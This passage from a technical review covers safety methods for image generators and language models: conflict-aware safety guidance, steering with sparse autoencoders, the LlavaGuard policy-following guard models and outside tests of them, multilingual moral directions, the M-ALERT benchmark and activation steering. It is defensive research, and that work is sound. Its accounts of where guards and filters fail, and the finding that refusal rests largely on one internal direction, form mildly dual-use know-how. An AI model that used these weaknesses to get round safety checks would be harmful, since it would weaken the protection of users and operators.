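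Long lists can cause problems with far fewer than 723 concepts. Xiang and colleagues found that hate terms and sexual terms conflict in Safe Latent Diffusion's list, then repeated the test with other lists, with SAFREE and with Stable Diffusion 3. Each row of the table uses the same 500 sexual prompts.

| Method and list | No protection | Hate terms | Sexual terms | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
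| Safe Latent Diffusion, 20 terms | 67.2% | 72.4% | 3.2% | 48.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, 7 category names | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, 42 detailed terms | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with guidance | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The full list gave less protection than the sexual terms in every row, so the loss of protection is well established. The evidence that suppressing one harm strengthens another is weaker. The hate terms raised the rate by about five points in three rows and made almost no difference in the other two. With 500 prompts, chance can produce a difference of several points. The three rows also share an unprotected baseline, so an unusually low baseline would affect all of them.

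The conflict also seems to come from how guidance works rather than from the concepts themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained an add-on only on hateful content, the share of images flagged for sexual prompts fell from 54% to 11%, compared with 16% after training on sexual content. They suspect the categories share visual features. Preference training can learn these features from examples, whereas guidance relies only on the direction the network associates with a few words.

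Xiang and colleagues' solution, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), chooses one category at each step:

1. Compute a noise estimate for each category of harm and subtract the no-prompt estimate. This gives a direction for each category.
2. Compute the prompt's direction in the same way.
3. Find the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's.
4. Apply Safe Latent Diffusion with the terms for that category only.

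Suppose the prompt's direction is (1, 0), and the directions for sexual content, violence and hate are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosines with the prompt are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, so the program steers away from sexual content. If violence has the highest cosine at a later step, the program steers away from violence instead.

This lowered the flagged share by only about a fifth on I2P, but from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, where a large proportion of the prompts are pornographic. The quality of harmless pictures stayed about the same. Most of the improvement on I2P came from sexual content, where the merged list had failed; the rate there fell by 61%, compared with 1% for harassment.

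Part of the improvement doesn't require changing the method. Replacing the 20 terms with synonyms lowered ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion's rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%. CASG reached a lower rate, 10.6%, with the same synonyms. Having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose the category from the prompt gave 12.3% with the original terms. On a third set of prompts, this approach did worse than the merged list, at 20.1% compared with 15.7%. One likely reason is that GPT-4o misclassified some prompts, and the program can't correct the choice during generation.

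CASG also slows generation from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds per picture when it uses seven categories. The SAFREE version adds almost no time, but it lowers the I2P rate by only about one percentage point.

### Generators without a no-prompt estimate

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 use a network called a U-Net. Most newer generators use transformers, the design behind language models, and process pieces of text and pieces of the picture together through many layers. The switch to transformers doesn't by itself rule out safety guidance, as the results for Stable Diffusion 3 show.

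The larger obstacle is distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what the original produced in many. According to *VSF* (2025), distilled models such as FLUX.1 Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo need fewer than eight steps and generally don't use classifier-free guidance. They make only one estimate per step, with the prompt, so Safe Latent Diffusion lacks the estimate without the prompt that it needs to subtract. Forcing these models to use classifier-free guidance ruins the pictures.

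One way around this is to subtract the unwanted concept inside the network's attention layers, where each part of the picture collects information from the words. *VSF* describes two methods that apply negative guidance to the output of these layers instead of to the final noise estimate. VSF, short for "value sign flip", reverses the sign of the information that comes from the unwanted words.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, instead change the image generator's internal values with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites those values as a few active features. They train it on the differences between the values for safe and unsafe versions of a prompt. During generation, their method moves the values either towards a safe pattern or away from features associated with harm.

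Their full method, SafeDIG, lowered the share of flagged images on I2P from 24.7% to 11.5% for FLUX.1 Dev and from 45.7% to 25.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Older defences transferred poorly to these models. SAFREE lowered the share to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but raised it to 30.1% on FLUX.1 Dev. The researchers had to adapt the older methods themselves, so better versions may be possible.

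The results depended considerably on which layers were steered. In a test of the autoencoder without the rest of the method, steering the text encoder of FLUX.1 Dev left 20.5% of the pictures flagged. Steering the middle layers left 18.9% flagged, and steering the late layers left 24.4%, hardly better than no protection. Xue and colleagues suggest that the text encoder acts before harmful ideas are attached to the picture, while in the late layers they are already mixed up with texture and layout.

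### Safety directions from language models

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), a team from Italy and Amazon Prime Video, found a safety direction in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and used it in image generators. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, they took 1,000 pairs of similar safe and unsafe prompts. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a pavement, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse lying there. The safety direction is the average difference between Llama's embeddings of the safe and unsafe prompts.

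The image generator's text encoder has a different embedding space, so the researchers run 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fit a mapping from one space to the other. They use this mapping to translate the safety direction, then add the result to every token of the user's prompt. The method doesn't need an estimate made without a prompt, so it works on distilled models. It also doesn't need unsafe examples for the image generator. The researchers used it on a video generator as well.

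The table gives the share of pictures flagged on I2P, followed by the similarity between pictures and captions for harmless prompts.

| Direction | FLUX.1 Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 0.319 | 38.4% / 0.332 | 30.4% / 0.319 |
| Random | 28.1% / 0.313 | 22.2% / 0.279 | 17.1% / 0.274 |
| Names of unsafe categories | 14.9% / 0.296 | 40.7% / 0.331 | 28.3% / 0.318 |
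| Generator's own, from the paired prompts | 8.5% / 0.306 | 16.3% / 0.318 | 9.1% / 0.288 |
| Llama, linear mapping | 11.0% / 0.306 | 17.1% / 0.319 | 10.5% / 0.287 |
| Llama, rotation | 3.8% / 0.308 | 8.7% / 0.297 | 0.2% / 0.249 |

The random direction, which served as a control, cut the rate on Z-Image-Turbo by nearly half, probably because it damaged the pictures so much that they contained less of anything, including unsafe content. The rotation's 0.2% on the same model is unconvincing for the same reason, since its pictures matched harmless captions even less well. The results on FLUX.1 Schnell are much better evidence, because the random direction made little difference there, while both directions from Llama removed most of the flagged pictures and only slightly reduced caption match.

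Defining unsafe content by the names of its categories, roughly as Safe Latent Diffusion does with its list, helped on FLUX.1 Schnell but hardly or not at all on the other two models. This suggests that pairs of examples define unsafe content more reliably than a list of words. It doesn't test Safe Latent Diffusion itself, because Poppi and colleagues added the direction to the text embeddings instead of subtracting noise estimates.

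The transfer also supports part of the Darmstadt group's original idea, since a distinction that a language model learned from text can correct an image generator. But as with the safety text, the judgement came from people, who had already decided which prompt in each pair was unsafe.

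## 2024–2026: LlavaGuard and models that judge images against a policy

Q16 gives a museum, a news agency and a children's app the same verdict on a picture, and changing its standard requires retraining the classifier. In 2024 the lab introduced LlavaGuard, a family of guard models that take a written safety policy along with the image, so an operator can change the standard by editing the policy. Lukas Helff, Felix Friedrich and colleagues presented the current version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, in the paper *LlavaGuard*.

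LlavaGuard builds on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. For each picture it returns a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a short reason, in a fixed format that other programs can process.

### The policy and its nine categories

The default policy covers nine categories:

- hate, humiliation and harassment
- violence, harm and cruelty
- sexual content
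- nudity
- criminal planning
- weapons and substance abuse
- self-harm
- animal cruelty
- disasters and emergencies

A tenth label covers pictures that fit none of them. Under each category, the policy lists what a picture "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. For example, it forbids visible genitalia but allows educational material about the body, and it forbids promoting alcohol but allows weapons in a legal and safe context. The category gives a picture's topic, and the rating shows whether it breaks the rules on that topic. A picture of a soldier with a rifle at a checkpoint belongs to the weapons category but is rated safe.

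An operator can move an item from one list to the other, for instance where cannabis is legal, or declare a whole category "non-violating".

The researchers illustrate this with a photograph of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Under the default policy, LlavaGuard rated it unsafe in the disasters category, and the stated reason was that the attack killed thousands of people and the picture could distress viewers. When the researchers changed the policy to allow images of disasters, LlavaGuard kept the category but changed the rating to safe, and the stated reason was that the policy explicitly allowed such content.

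The change is correct, but the first verdict is debatable. The default policy forbids content about people who died or suffered in a disaster, but it allows respectful news coverage and factual material about historical disasters. The stated reason doesn't mention this exception and cites viewers' distress, which isn't one of the policy's criteria. Another example is an old photograph of a man beside a bus and a sign reading "Colored Waiting Room". The policy allows discussion of historical discrimination, and the model the lab built LlavaGuard from rated the picture safe, calling it a historical photograph. LlavaGuard rated it unsafe, matching the researchers' label.

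### Five versions of each unsafe picture

The researchers started with SMID, the photo collection they had used for Q16. It has many violent pictures but hardly any sexual ones and few of self-harm or animal cruelty, so they added pictures from Google and Bing until each category had at least 100. They then labelled every picture themselves with a category and one of four grades: generally safe, barely safe, moderately unsafe or highly unsafe.

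To teach the model to follow the policy, they repeated the unsafe pictures with altered policies. Take a photo of someone drinking from a bottle of alcohol, which the default policy forbids:

| Policy | Correct rating |
|---|---|
| Default | Unsafe |
| Weapons and substance abuse allowed | Safe |
| Other categories allowed, such as nudity or animal cruelty | Unsafe |

Every row has the same picture, so a model that looks only at the picture can't get all the ratings right. The third row keeps the model from learning to rate a picture safe whenever the policy contains an exception.

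The collection is small. The published counts list 5,466 samples but only 3,242 different pictures, 556 of them unsafe. Each unsafe picture appears five times: once with the default policy, once with its own category allowed, and three times with other categories allowed. It counts as unsafe in every case except when its own category is allowed, which gives 4 × 556 = 2,224 unsafe samples, the number the researchers report.

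The altered policies only relax the rules, so the model gets no training examples in which a new prohibition makes a harmless picture unsafe. They also exempt whole categories in a standard wording, so a model could do well by finding that wording and checking whether the exempt category matches the picture's topic, without learning to apply individual rules.

The lab's 2024 models had 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. That year's *LlavaGuard* workshop paper covered the two smaller ones. The 2025 models are smaller and start from newer vision-language models. The new LlavaGuard versions have 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers also trained QwenGuard-3B and QwenGuard-7B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Each training run took less than four hours on five graphics cards. The smallest model needs 0.075 seconds per picture, so it could check the 1.3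 million images in ImageNet in about 27 hours on one card.

### Results on the lab's own test

The test set has 824 samples held out of training. The table gives three measures. Recall is the share of unsafe samples that a model flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe samples that the model passes. Policy exceptions are unsafe pictures whose category the policy allows, and the last column gives the share of them that the model correctly rated safe. The researchers published this share only as part of a combined score, from which it can be calculated.

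| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Exceptions rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (Meta) | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Llava-OneVision-7B, before the lab's training | 60.8% | 29.2% | 72% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 66.9% | 45.2% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before the lab's training | 67.6% | 49.2% | 60% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 82% |
| Siglip2Guard | 73.7% | 75.6% | 24% |
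| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 86% |
| QwenGuard-3B | 88.7% | 87.8% | 81% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 89.7% | 88.9% | 80% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 89% |

All four of the lab's models scored much higher than the other models, and even the smallest did better than GPT-4o. The older Q16 reached 69.7%, although its training data included some of the test images.

The combined score, which the researchers call the policy exception score, is the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and the last column:

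score = 2 × exceptions × accuracy / (exceptions + accuracy)

This score can mislead. A program that rates everything safe gets every exception right and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so its score is 2 × 100 × 50 / 150 = 66.7. Llama Guard 3 Vision rated almost everything safe and got 66.9, more than the much more capable Qwen2.5-VL-72B (60.1). Accuracy on the exceptions is informative only for models that also find most of the unsafe pictures.

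Siglip2Guard is the most useful baseline because the researchers trained this ordinary image classifier on the same pictures as LlavaGuard, with the same information about what the lab considers unsafe. It can't follow a policy, but that only partly explains why it scores lower. Without the exceptions, its balanced accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 91% for LlavaGuard-7B. The larger model is evidently better at recognising unsafe content even when the policy stays the same.

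The other comparisons favour the lab's models. The same people wrote the policy and labelled both the training and the test pictures, so LlavaGuard, unlike its competitors, had learned their judgements. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a model that Meta built to check prompts and replies in conversations that involve images. The model's recall of 0.6% shows that it is unsuited to sorting pictures, but doesn't measure how well it does its intended job.

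The test is also small. The 450 samples made from unsafe pictures use only 90 different pictures, ten per category, so results for a single category are very uncertain. LlavaGuard-7B was right on 93.9% of the clear cases and 87.8% of the borderline ones. Its error rate was therefore twice as high on borderline cases, though the researchers call the gap minimal. They also found that the model sometimes misunderstands writing in pictures. For example, it flagged signs prohibiting the sexual harassment of nurses.

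### Auditing ImageNet and generated images

The lab used LlavaGuard to repeat its earlier audit of ImageNet. The model assigned about 105,000 images to one of the nine categories but rated only 20,000 unsafe, half as many as Q16 had flagged. Rating safety separately from topic mattered most for the weapons and drugs category, where 36,000 images matched the topic and 11,000 violated the policy. This is an improvement on Q16, which often flagged images simply because they showed objects such as revolvers.

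The researchers did not report how many of the 20,000 flags were correct. As with Q16, even a low error rate would matter, because wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless images would produce about 6,500 flags, a third of the total.

The researchers also tested the effect of deleting the flagged images by training an image classifier on ImageNet with and without them. Overall accuracy was practically the same (67.2% and 67.4%), but the filter had removed up to 55% of the images in some classes, including assault rifles, tanks and syringes. In the ten classes that lost the most images, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 46.9%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A developer who needs a classifier to recognise syringes should therefore adjust the policy before filtering.

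The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate ten images for each of 1,100 prompts selected from I2P. LlavaGuard rated 20% of the images unsafe. Q16 and NudeNet together had flagged 38% of the same generator's images on the full set of I2P prompts. These figures don't show which method is more accurate, because the prompts differed.

Three colleagues each checked LlavaGuard's assessments of 105 real and generated images to measure its agreement with people. They accepted 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the reasons. The procedure probably inflated these figures. Participants saw the model's assessment before giving their own opinion, and disagreeing took more effort because choosing "incorrect" opened three more menus, while "correct" led straight to the next image. The images were also selected at random from large collections of mostly harmless pictures, on which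 agreement is easy. A better study would have asked people to rate the images before seeing the model's assessment.

### Annotators and stated reasons

The annotators who labelled the training data were all white men between 20 and 40. LlavaGuard's flexible policy is therefore based on a much narrower set of judgements than Q16, which used ratings from more than 2,700 people. The annotators discussed difficult cases until they agreed, which made the labels consistent but left no record of disagreement. The agreement study had a more varied group of participants, two women and one man, but three people were too few to show whether different groups would judge the pictures differently.

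An operator can rewrite the policy, but the annotators' views still influence how LlavaGuard applies it, because the model learned from their labels how to interpret terms like "demeaning", "romanticizes" and "respectful news coverage". The verdict on the September 11 photograph suggests that this learned interpretation can matter more than the policy's wording.

Llava-34B, an open vision-language model, wrote the reasons in the training data. The researchers gave it each image with the human rating and category, and had it write a justification. GPT-4o scored these guided reasons 9.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.8 for reasons that Llava-34B wrote without seeing the labels. The guided reasons fit the policy and the rating better, but they are justifications for a conclusion that humans had already reached.

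For policy exceptions, Llava-34B described the picture and its relation to the category, and the researchers appended a fixed sentence stating that the policy allowed such content. LlavaGuard's reason for accepting the September 11 photograph ends with almost exactly this sentence. The model would have learned to write it even if it reached its verdict without using the policy.

The order of the output adds to the doubt, because the instructions put the rating first, then the category and then the reason. Language models write text in order, so the written reason can't have influenced the rating before it. A moderator can still use the reason to see what the model supposedly recognised and to spot obvious mistakes. To test whether the reason explains the rating, researchers would have to remove the feature it mentions from the picture and check whether the rating changes.

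### Unfamiliar pictures

Outside tests have been much less favourable than the lab's own. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the 34B model from 2024 with its own guard model and GPT-4o on six collections, each containing a single kind of unsafe picture.

| Collection | LlavaGuard-34B | GPT-4o | SafeVision-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual images | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Cigarettes | 91% | 94% | 97% |
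| Violence | 21% | 87% | 89% |
| Gunmen | 13% | 72% | 73% |
| Weapons | 0% | 83% | 99% |
| Hanging | 0% | 72% | 82% |

LlavaGuard may have recognised the content and still scored exactly zero. Its default policy doesn't forbid a picture merely because it contains a gun, so the model may have kept applying that policy instead of the one in the test. That would still be a serious failure for a model meant to follow its instructions. The zero for hanging is harder to explain because self-harm is one of LlavaGuard's own categories, but a mismatch in category names or output format may have caused it. GPT-4o also rated the quality of each model's explanations, giving LlavaGuard 5.7 out of 10 and SafeVision 9.0.

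Xu and colleagues attributed LlavaGuard's weak results to overfitting, which they think comes from its small dataset and its single question and answer per picture. They had an interest in the outcome, and their test provides little evidence about the 2025 models, which have a different base. But independent results for QwenGuard-7B, one of the 2025 models, are consistent with theirs.

Those results come from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026). On UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues had used to test Q16, QwenGuard-7B got an F1 score of 0.44. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the lab had built it from, got 0.42, so the lab's training had barely improved performance on these images. On the lab's own test, QwenGuard-7B's recall and precision correspond to an F1 score of 0.88.

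QwenGuard-7B seems to do worse than Q16 on UnsafeBench. Q16's published scores are higher in six of the seven categories for which both have results, including hate (0.53 compared with 0.26) and violence (0.65 compared with 0.50). QwenGuard-7B scored higher only for self-harm. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores may come from different parts of UnsafeBench. Piao and colleagues also gave QwenGuard-7B OpenAI's content policy, which it had not seen in training.

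They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the lab's data by letting it write its own answers and rewarding it when the verdict was correct, rather than having it imitate the lab's written answers. This raised the score on UnsafeBench to 0.62, a large improvement from the same data, so the small dataset can't fully explain QwenGuard's weakness.

### Unfamiliar policies

Piao and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow new policies. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a safe copy of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled about 60 pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allows everything, and the strictest forbids even a kiss. The table gives F1 scores in percent, except for the most permissive policy, where no picture is unsafe and the figure is the percentage of pictures rated safe.

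| Model | 1 (most permissive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16 | 14 | 33 | 66 | 52 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 45 | 6 | 14 | 37 | 51 |

QwenGuard-7B did worse than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under all five policies, so the training meant to make the model follow policies had apparently made it less able to follow new ones. LlavaGuard-7B did better than QwenGuard-7B under most policies, but the table has no results for LlavaGuard's base model, so we can't tell whether training helped or harmed it.

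The results differ most clearly from the lab's own under the most permissive policy. QwenGuard-7B accepted 80% of the lab's policy exceptions but only 16% of the pictures here, though this policy allows all of them. This would be expected if the model had learned to recognise the lab's standard wording for exceptions. The low rate is also partly due to the test policy, which mentions limits on incitement and harassment. The untrained model accepted fewer than half of the pictures too.

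*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same ability more directly. Its benchmark combines 265 pictures with 28 policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and family entertainment. A medical policy might allow a nude picture that a family policy forbids. A model gets credit for such a picture only if it answers correctly under both policies, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

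| Model | F1 | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Here QwenGuard-7B did better than the model it came from and better than the guards from Meta and Google. But it still got fewer than one pair in ten right, even though it was designed to follow the policy. Some of the policies concern privacy, brands and text in images, which the lab's nine categories don't cover. Song and colleagues didn't test LlavaGuard-7B, which might have done somewhat better.

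Their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, uses an idea very similar to LlavaGuard's policy exceptions, but applies it more strictly. LlavaGuard's training treats the versions of a picture as separate examples. Song and colleagues add a penalty that compares two of them:

penalty = max(0, margin − (unsafe score under the forbidding policy − unsafe score under the permitting policy))

With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.4, the penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It reaches zero only when the scores differ by at least 1, so the model has to respond to the policy. Without this term, the model's F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Changing the policy while keeping the picture was therefore a good idea, but it works much better when training compares the two versions directly and uses more varied policies.

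Song and colleagues also found that training the model to write out its reasoning lowered its F1 score to 64.6. This is evidence against the lab's hope that written reasons help a model learn to judge correctly, though the two groups trained their models differently.

### Newer guard models

Guard models now differ mainly in how much of the policy an operator can change. Llama Guard 4's policy is largely fixed. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026), the model applies its own list of harms unless a developer overrides this default. Operators can change ShieldGemma 2's instructions, but tests by Piao and Song and their colleagues suggest it follows them poorly.

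OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the user supplies and reasons about it before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the model as text-only, so it can't replace LlavaGuard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run.

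Shieldstral, a 3B model from the French company Mistral, handles both text and images. The operator asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture promotes violence, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (*Shieldstral*, 2026) trained it on about 54 million samples, some 4.5 million of them with images. Many of these pair the same content with different questions, so the model can't rely on the content alone. Its average F1 score on three image benchmarks was 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best model. On a text benchmark with new categories, it scored 91.3%, slightly below the 94.1% of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard.

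LlavaGuard-7B still had the highest score, 81.4%, on LlavaGuard's test set, which was one of the three image benchmarks. The lab's own figures for recall and precision correspond to a score of about 90%, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because some of the pictures were no longer available.

The newest guards also cover more than single images. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks questions and answers containing text and images against each active rule in turn, and operators can add rules. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for generated video with sound, uses SingGuard, Shieldstral and a model from Nvidia as its vision-language guards.

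LlavaGuard is still a good choice for sorting pictures by the lab's nine categories, if the user largely agrees with its annotators. It is small and fast, and anyone can download the model and its data, although the lab's public demonstration is for non-commercial use only. For a substantially different policy, PolicyShiftGuard and the large general models perform much better, and an operator should test any of them on pictures labelled under that policy. Piao and colleagues used the lab's dataset both to train their competing model and to build their benchmark.

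## 2023–2026: moral and safety directions in later language models

LlavaGuard relies on human-written rules and human-labelled images, whereas the researchers found the moral direction in BERT without any moral labels. But they had found it only in English and used it only to filter another model's text. Later work tested whether the method works in other languages, and whether a direction inside a text generator can be used to change the text it generates.

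### Moral directions in five languages

Hämmerl and colleagues computed moral directions for Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. For each language they used a BERT-like model trained mainly on that language, and they compared these five models with XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. They machine-translated the lab's verbs and template questions, then ran the same principal component analysis as before.

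The method needs embeddings of whole sentences. A sentence version of XLM-R already existed, but its developers had trained it to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding, which could erase the cultural differences the researchers were looking for. So the researchers trained their own versions on the same kind of labelled sentence pairs as SBERT, translated into each language, without indicating which sentences were translations of each other.

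The table shows how closely the moral scores correlated with people's answers.

| Language | Single-language model | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| German | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Chinese | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Neither kind of model was better overall. XLM-R did worst in Czech, where it had only 4.4 gigabytes of training text, compared with 80 for the Czech model. But it matched the Arabic model with only 5.4 gigabytes of Arabic text, compared with that model's 24, so the amount of text explains only part of the pattern.

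The human answers in this comparison came from the online participants in the BERT study. Nobody had collected answers specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The 0.76 for Arabic therefore shows that the Arabic model ranks actions much as an international group does, but not that it has learned the norms of Arabic speakers.

Scores also correlated strongly across languages, averaging 0.90 between any two of the five single-language models and 0.89 between any two languages within XLM-R. Most people everywhere would presumably rank greeting a friend above killing people, so high correlations on such phrases are unsurprising. The translated training sentences may also have raised them. German and Chinese scores correlated more strongly with English ones in XLM-R than in the single-language models, which the researchers saw as possible interference from English. Arabic and Czech scores,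 however, correlated less strongly with each other in XLM-R (0.78) than in the single-language models (0.89).

To see where the scores differed, the researchers used film subtitles in English and either German or Czech. For each combination of models, they read the 500 sentence pairs with the largest differences and found mostly errors. XLM-R gave "pure poison" a score of 0.65 in German and −0.69 in English, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". It gave "I'll strangle you!" 0.90 in German, higher than its score for doing someone a favour in English (0.73). Czech sentences containing the word for "crowbar" got very positive scores. In English, "Traitors ... like you!" got a positive score, most likely because of the words "like you".

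The last test used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Hämmerl and colleagues simplified the questions, removed negations and reworded statements whose scores had the wrong sign. Even with these changes, no model reproduced the average pattern of people in any country for which they had data.

Part of the reason is that the national differences were small. In the German, American and Czech surveys, individuals or political camps differed more than the countries did. Most respondents also came from universities, and a language doesn't represent a single culture, since English or Arabic text comes from many countries. A model that mistakes poison for a present doesn't score accurately enough to pick up such small national differences.

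### Equal safety across languages

The lab's later benchmark, M-ALERT, looks for differences in safety between languages. Such differences ought not to exist, unlike those Hämmerl and colleagues were looking for. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) translated about 15,000 English prompts in 32 risk categories into German, French, Spanish and Italian. Three systems translated every prompt, one model picked the best version and another checked its quality. The researchers then collected answers from about 40 language models, ten of which they studied in detail, and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each answer was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for five of those ten.

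| Model | English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Mistral Small | 93.5 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.6 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 68.8 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 63.4 |

The researchers call a model safe in a language if at least 99% of its answers are safe. None of the ten models met this threshold in all five languages, but the threshold is arbitrary and most of the differences between languages are small. English was the least safe language for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small.

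The gaps within single categories are much larger. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to only 55% of the English prompts about propaganda, compared with 93–98% in the other languages. The overall figure is a plain average of the 32 categories, so this one category accounts for about three quarters of the model's gap between English and German. Llama 3 gave safe answers to 68% of the Italian prompts about tax crime, but to at least 93% of the German, French and Spanish ones. For anyone deploying a model in several languages, the results by category are more useful than the average.

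Llama Guard 3 may be more accurate in some languages than others. The researchers had people check a sample of its verdicts, but an error rate that varied by one or two points could still produce most of the differences in the table, though hardly a gap of 40 points. Equal treatment is also a debatable goal for some categories. Several models did poorly on cannabis, which is legal in only some places, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest that users select the categories that fit their own policy.

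M-ALERT measures only what a model writes. If a model gives a dangerous answer in Italian, the benchmark can't show whether the model failed to detect that the request was dangerous or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have to look at the model's internal activations to find out.

### Adding a direction during generation

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, the hidden state, from which the later layers work out the next token. Steering changes this list in three steps:

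1. Run the model on two sets of contrasting prompts, such as abusive and polite ones, and record the hidden states at one layer.
2. Average the hidden states of each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering direction.
3. While the model writes, add a multiple of this direction to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

If the average hidden state is (4, 2) for the abusive prompts and (1, 3) for the polite ones, subtracting the polite average from the abusive one gives the direction (3, −1). Adding this direction with a strength of −0.5 changes a hidden state of (5, 2) to (3.5, 2.5), which is closer to the polite average. Safety directions for image generators come from the same kind of subtraction.

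*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* credits Andy Zou and colleagues, among others, with developing this approach, which their 2023 paper called representation engineering. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. This was stronger evidence than a correlation with people's answers, because it concerned the model's behavior.

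Moral directions can change a model's answers too. *Tracing Moral Foundations* steered 14 models along separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then had them fill in a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and direction, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. But the size of the shift at a given strength varied widely between models. Training Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions more than tripled its response to steering, while the equivalent training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, which an operator who only wanted more weight on loyalty might not expect. The questionnaire is a limited test, since a model that rates loyalty highly may not act loyally.

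Such side effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered three models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effect on the others. Strengthening one behaviour could strengthen a second, while strengthening the second weakened the first. The similarity between two directions, the obvious predictor, explained at most 23% of the effects. The researchers' own method could predict many of these effects in advance, so developers may be able to screen a steering direction before using it.

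Strong steering can also ruin the text, a problem known as oversteering. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, search for a push that raises a given reward, such as a rating of how helpful an answer is, and penalise the push for changing the probabilities of the next token. The penalty is approximately

penalty = ½ × variance of the changes in the tokens' scores

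where likelier tokens count for more. A push that raises every token's score by 2 costs nothing, because the probabilities stay the same. If there are two equally likely tokens and the push raises the score of only one by 2, the variance is 1 and the penalty is 0.5. Two pushes of equal length can therefore have very different costs. In six of seven tests on preference and programming tasks, the method achieved the highest average reward, and the text remained about as coherent as when a program simply generates several answers and keeps the best one. The approximation holds only for small pushes, though, and oversteering is a problem of large ones.

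### SCAR: a feature reserved for toxicity

A difference between two averages contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the abusive prompts are also shorter or mention politics more often, the direction will partly represent length or politics. Sparse autoencoders may help because they split a hidden state into separate features. But developers normally train them without labels, so nobody knows beforehand which feature represents toxicity, or whether any does.

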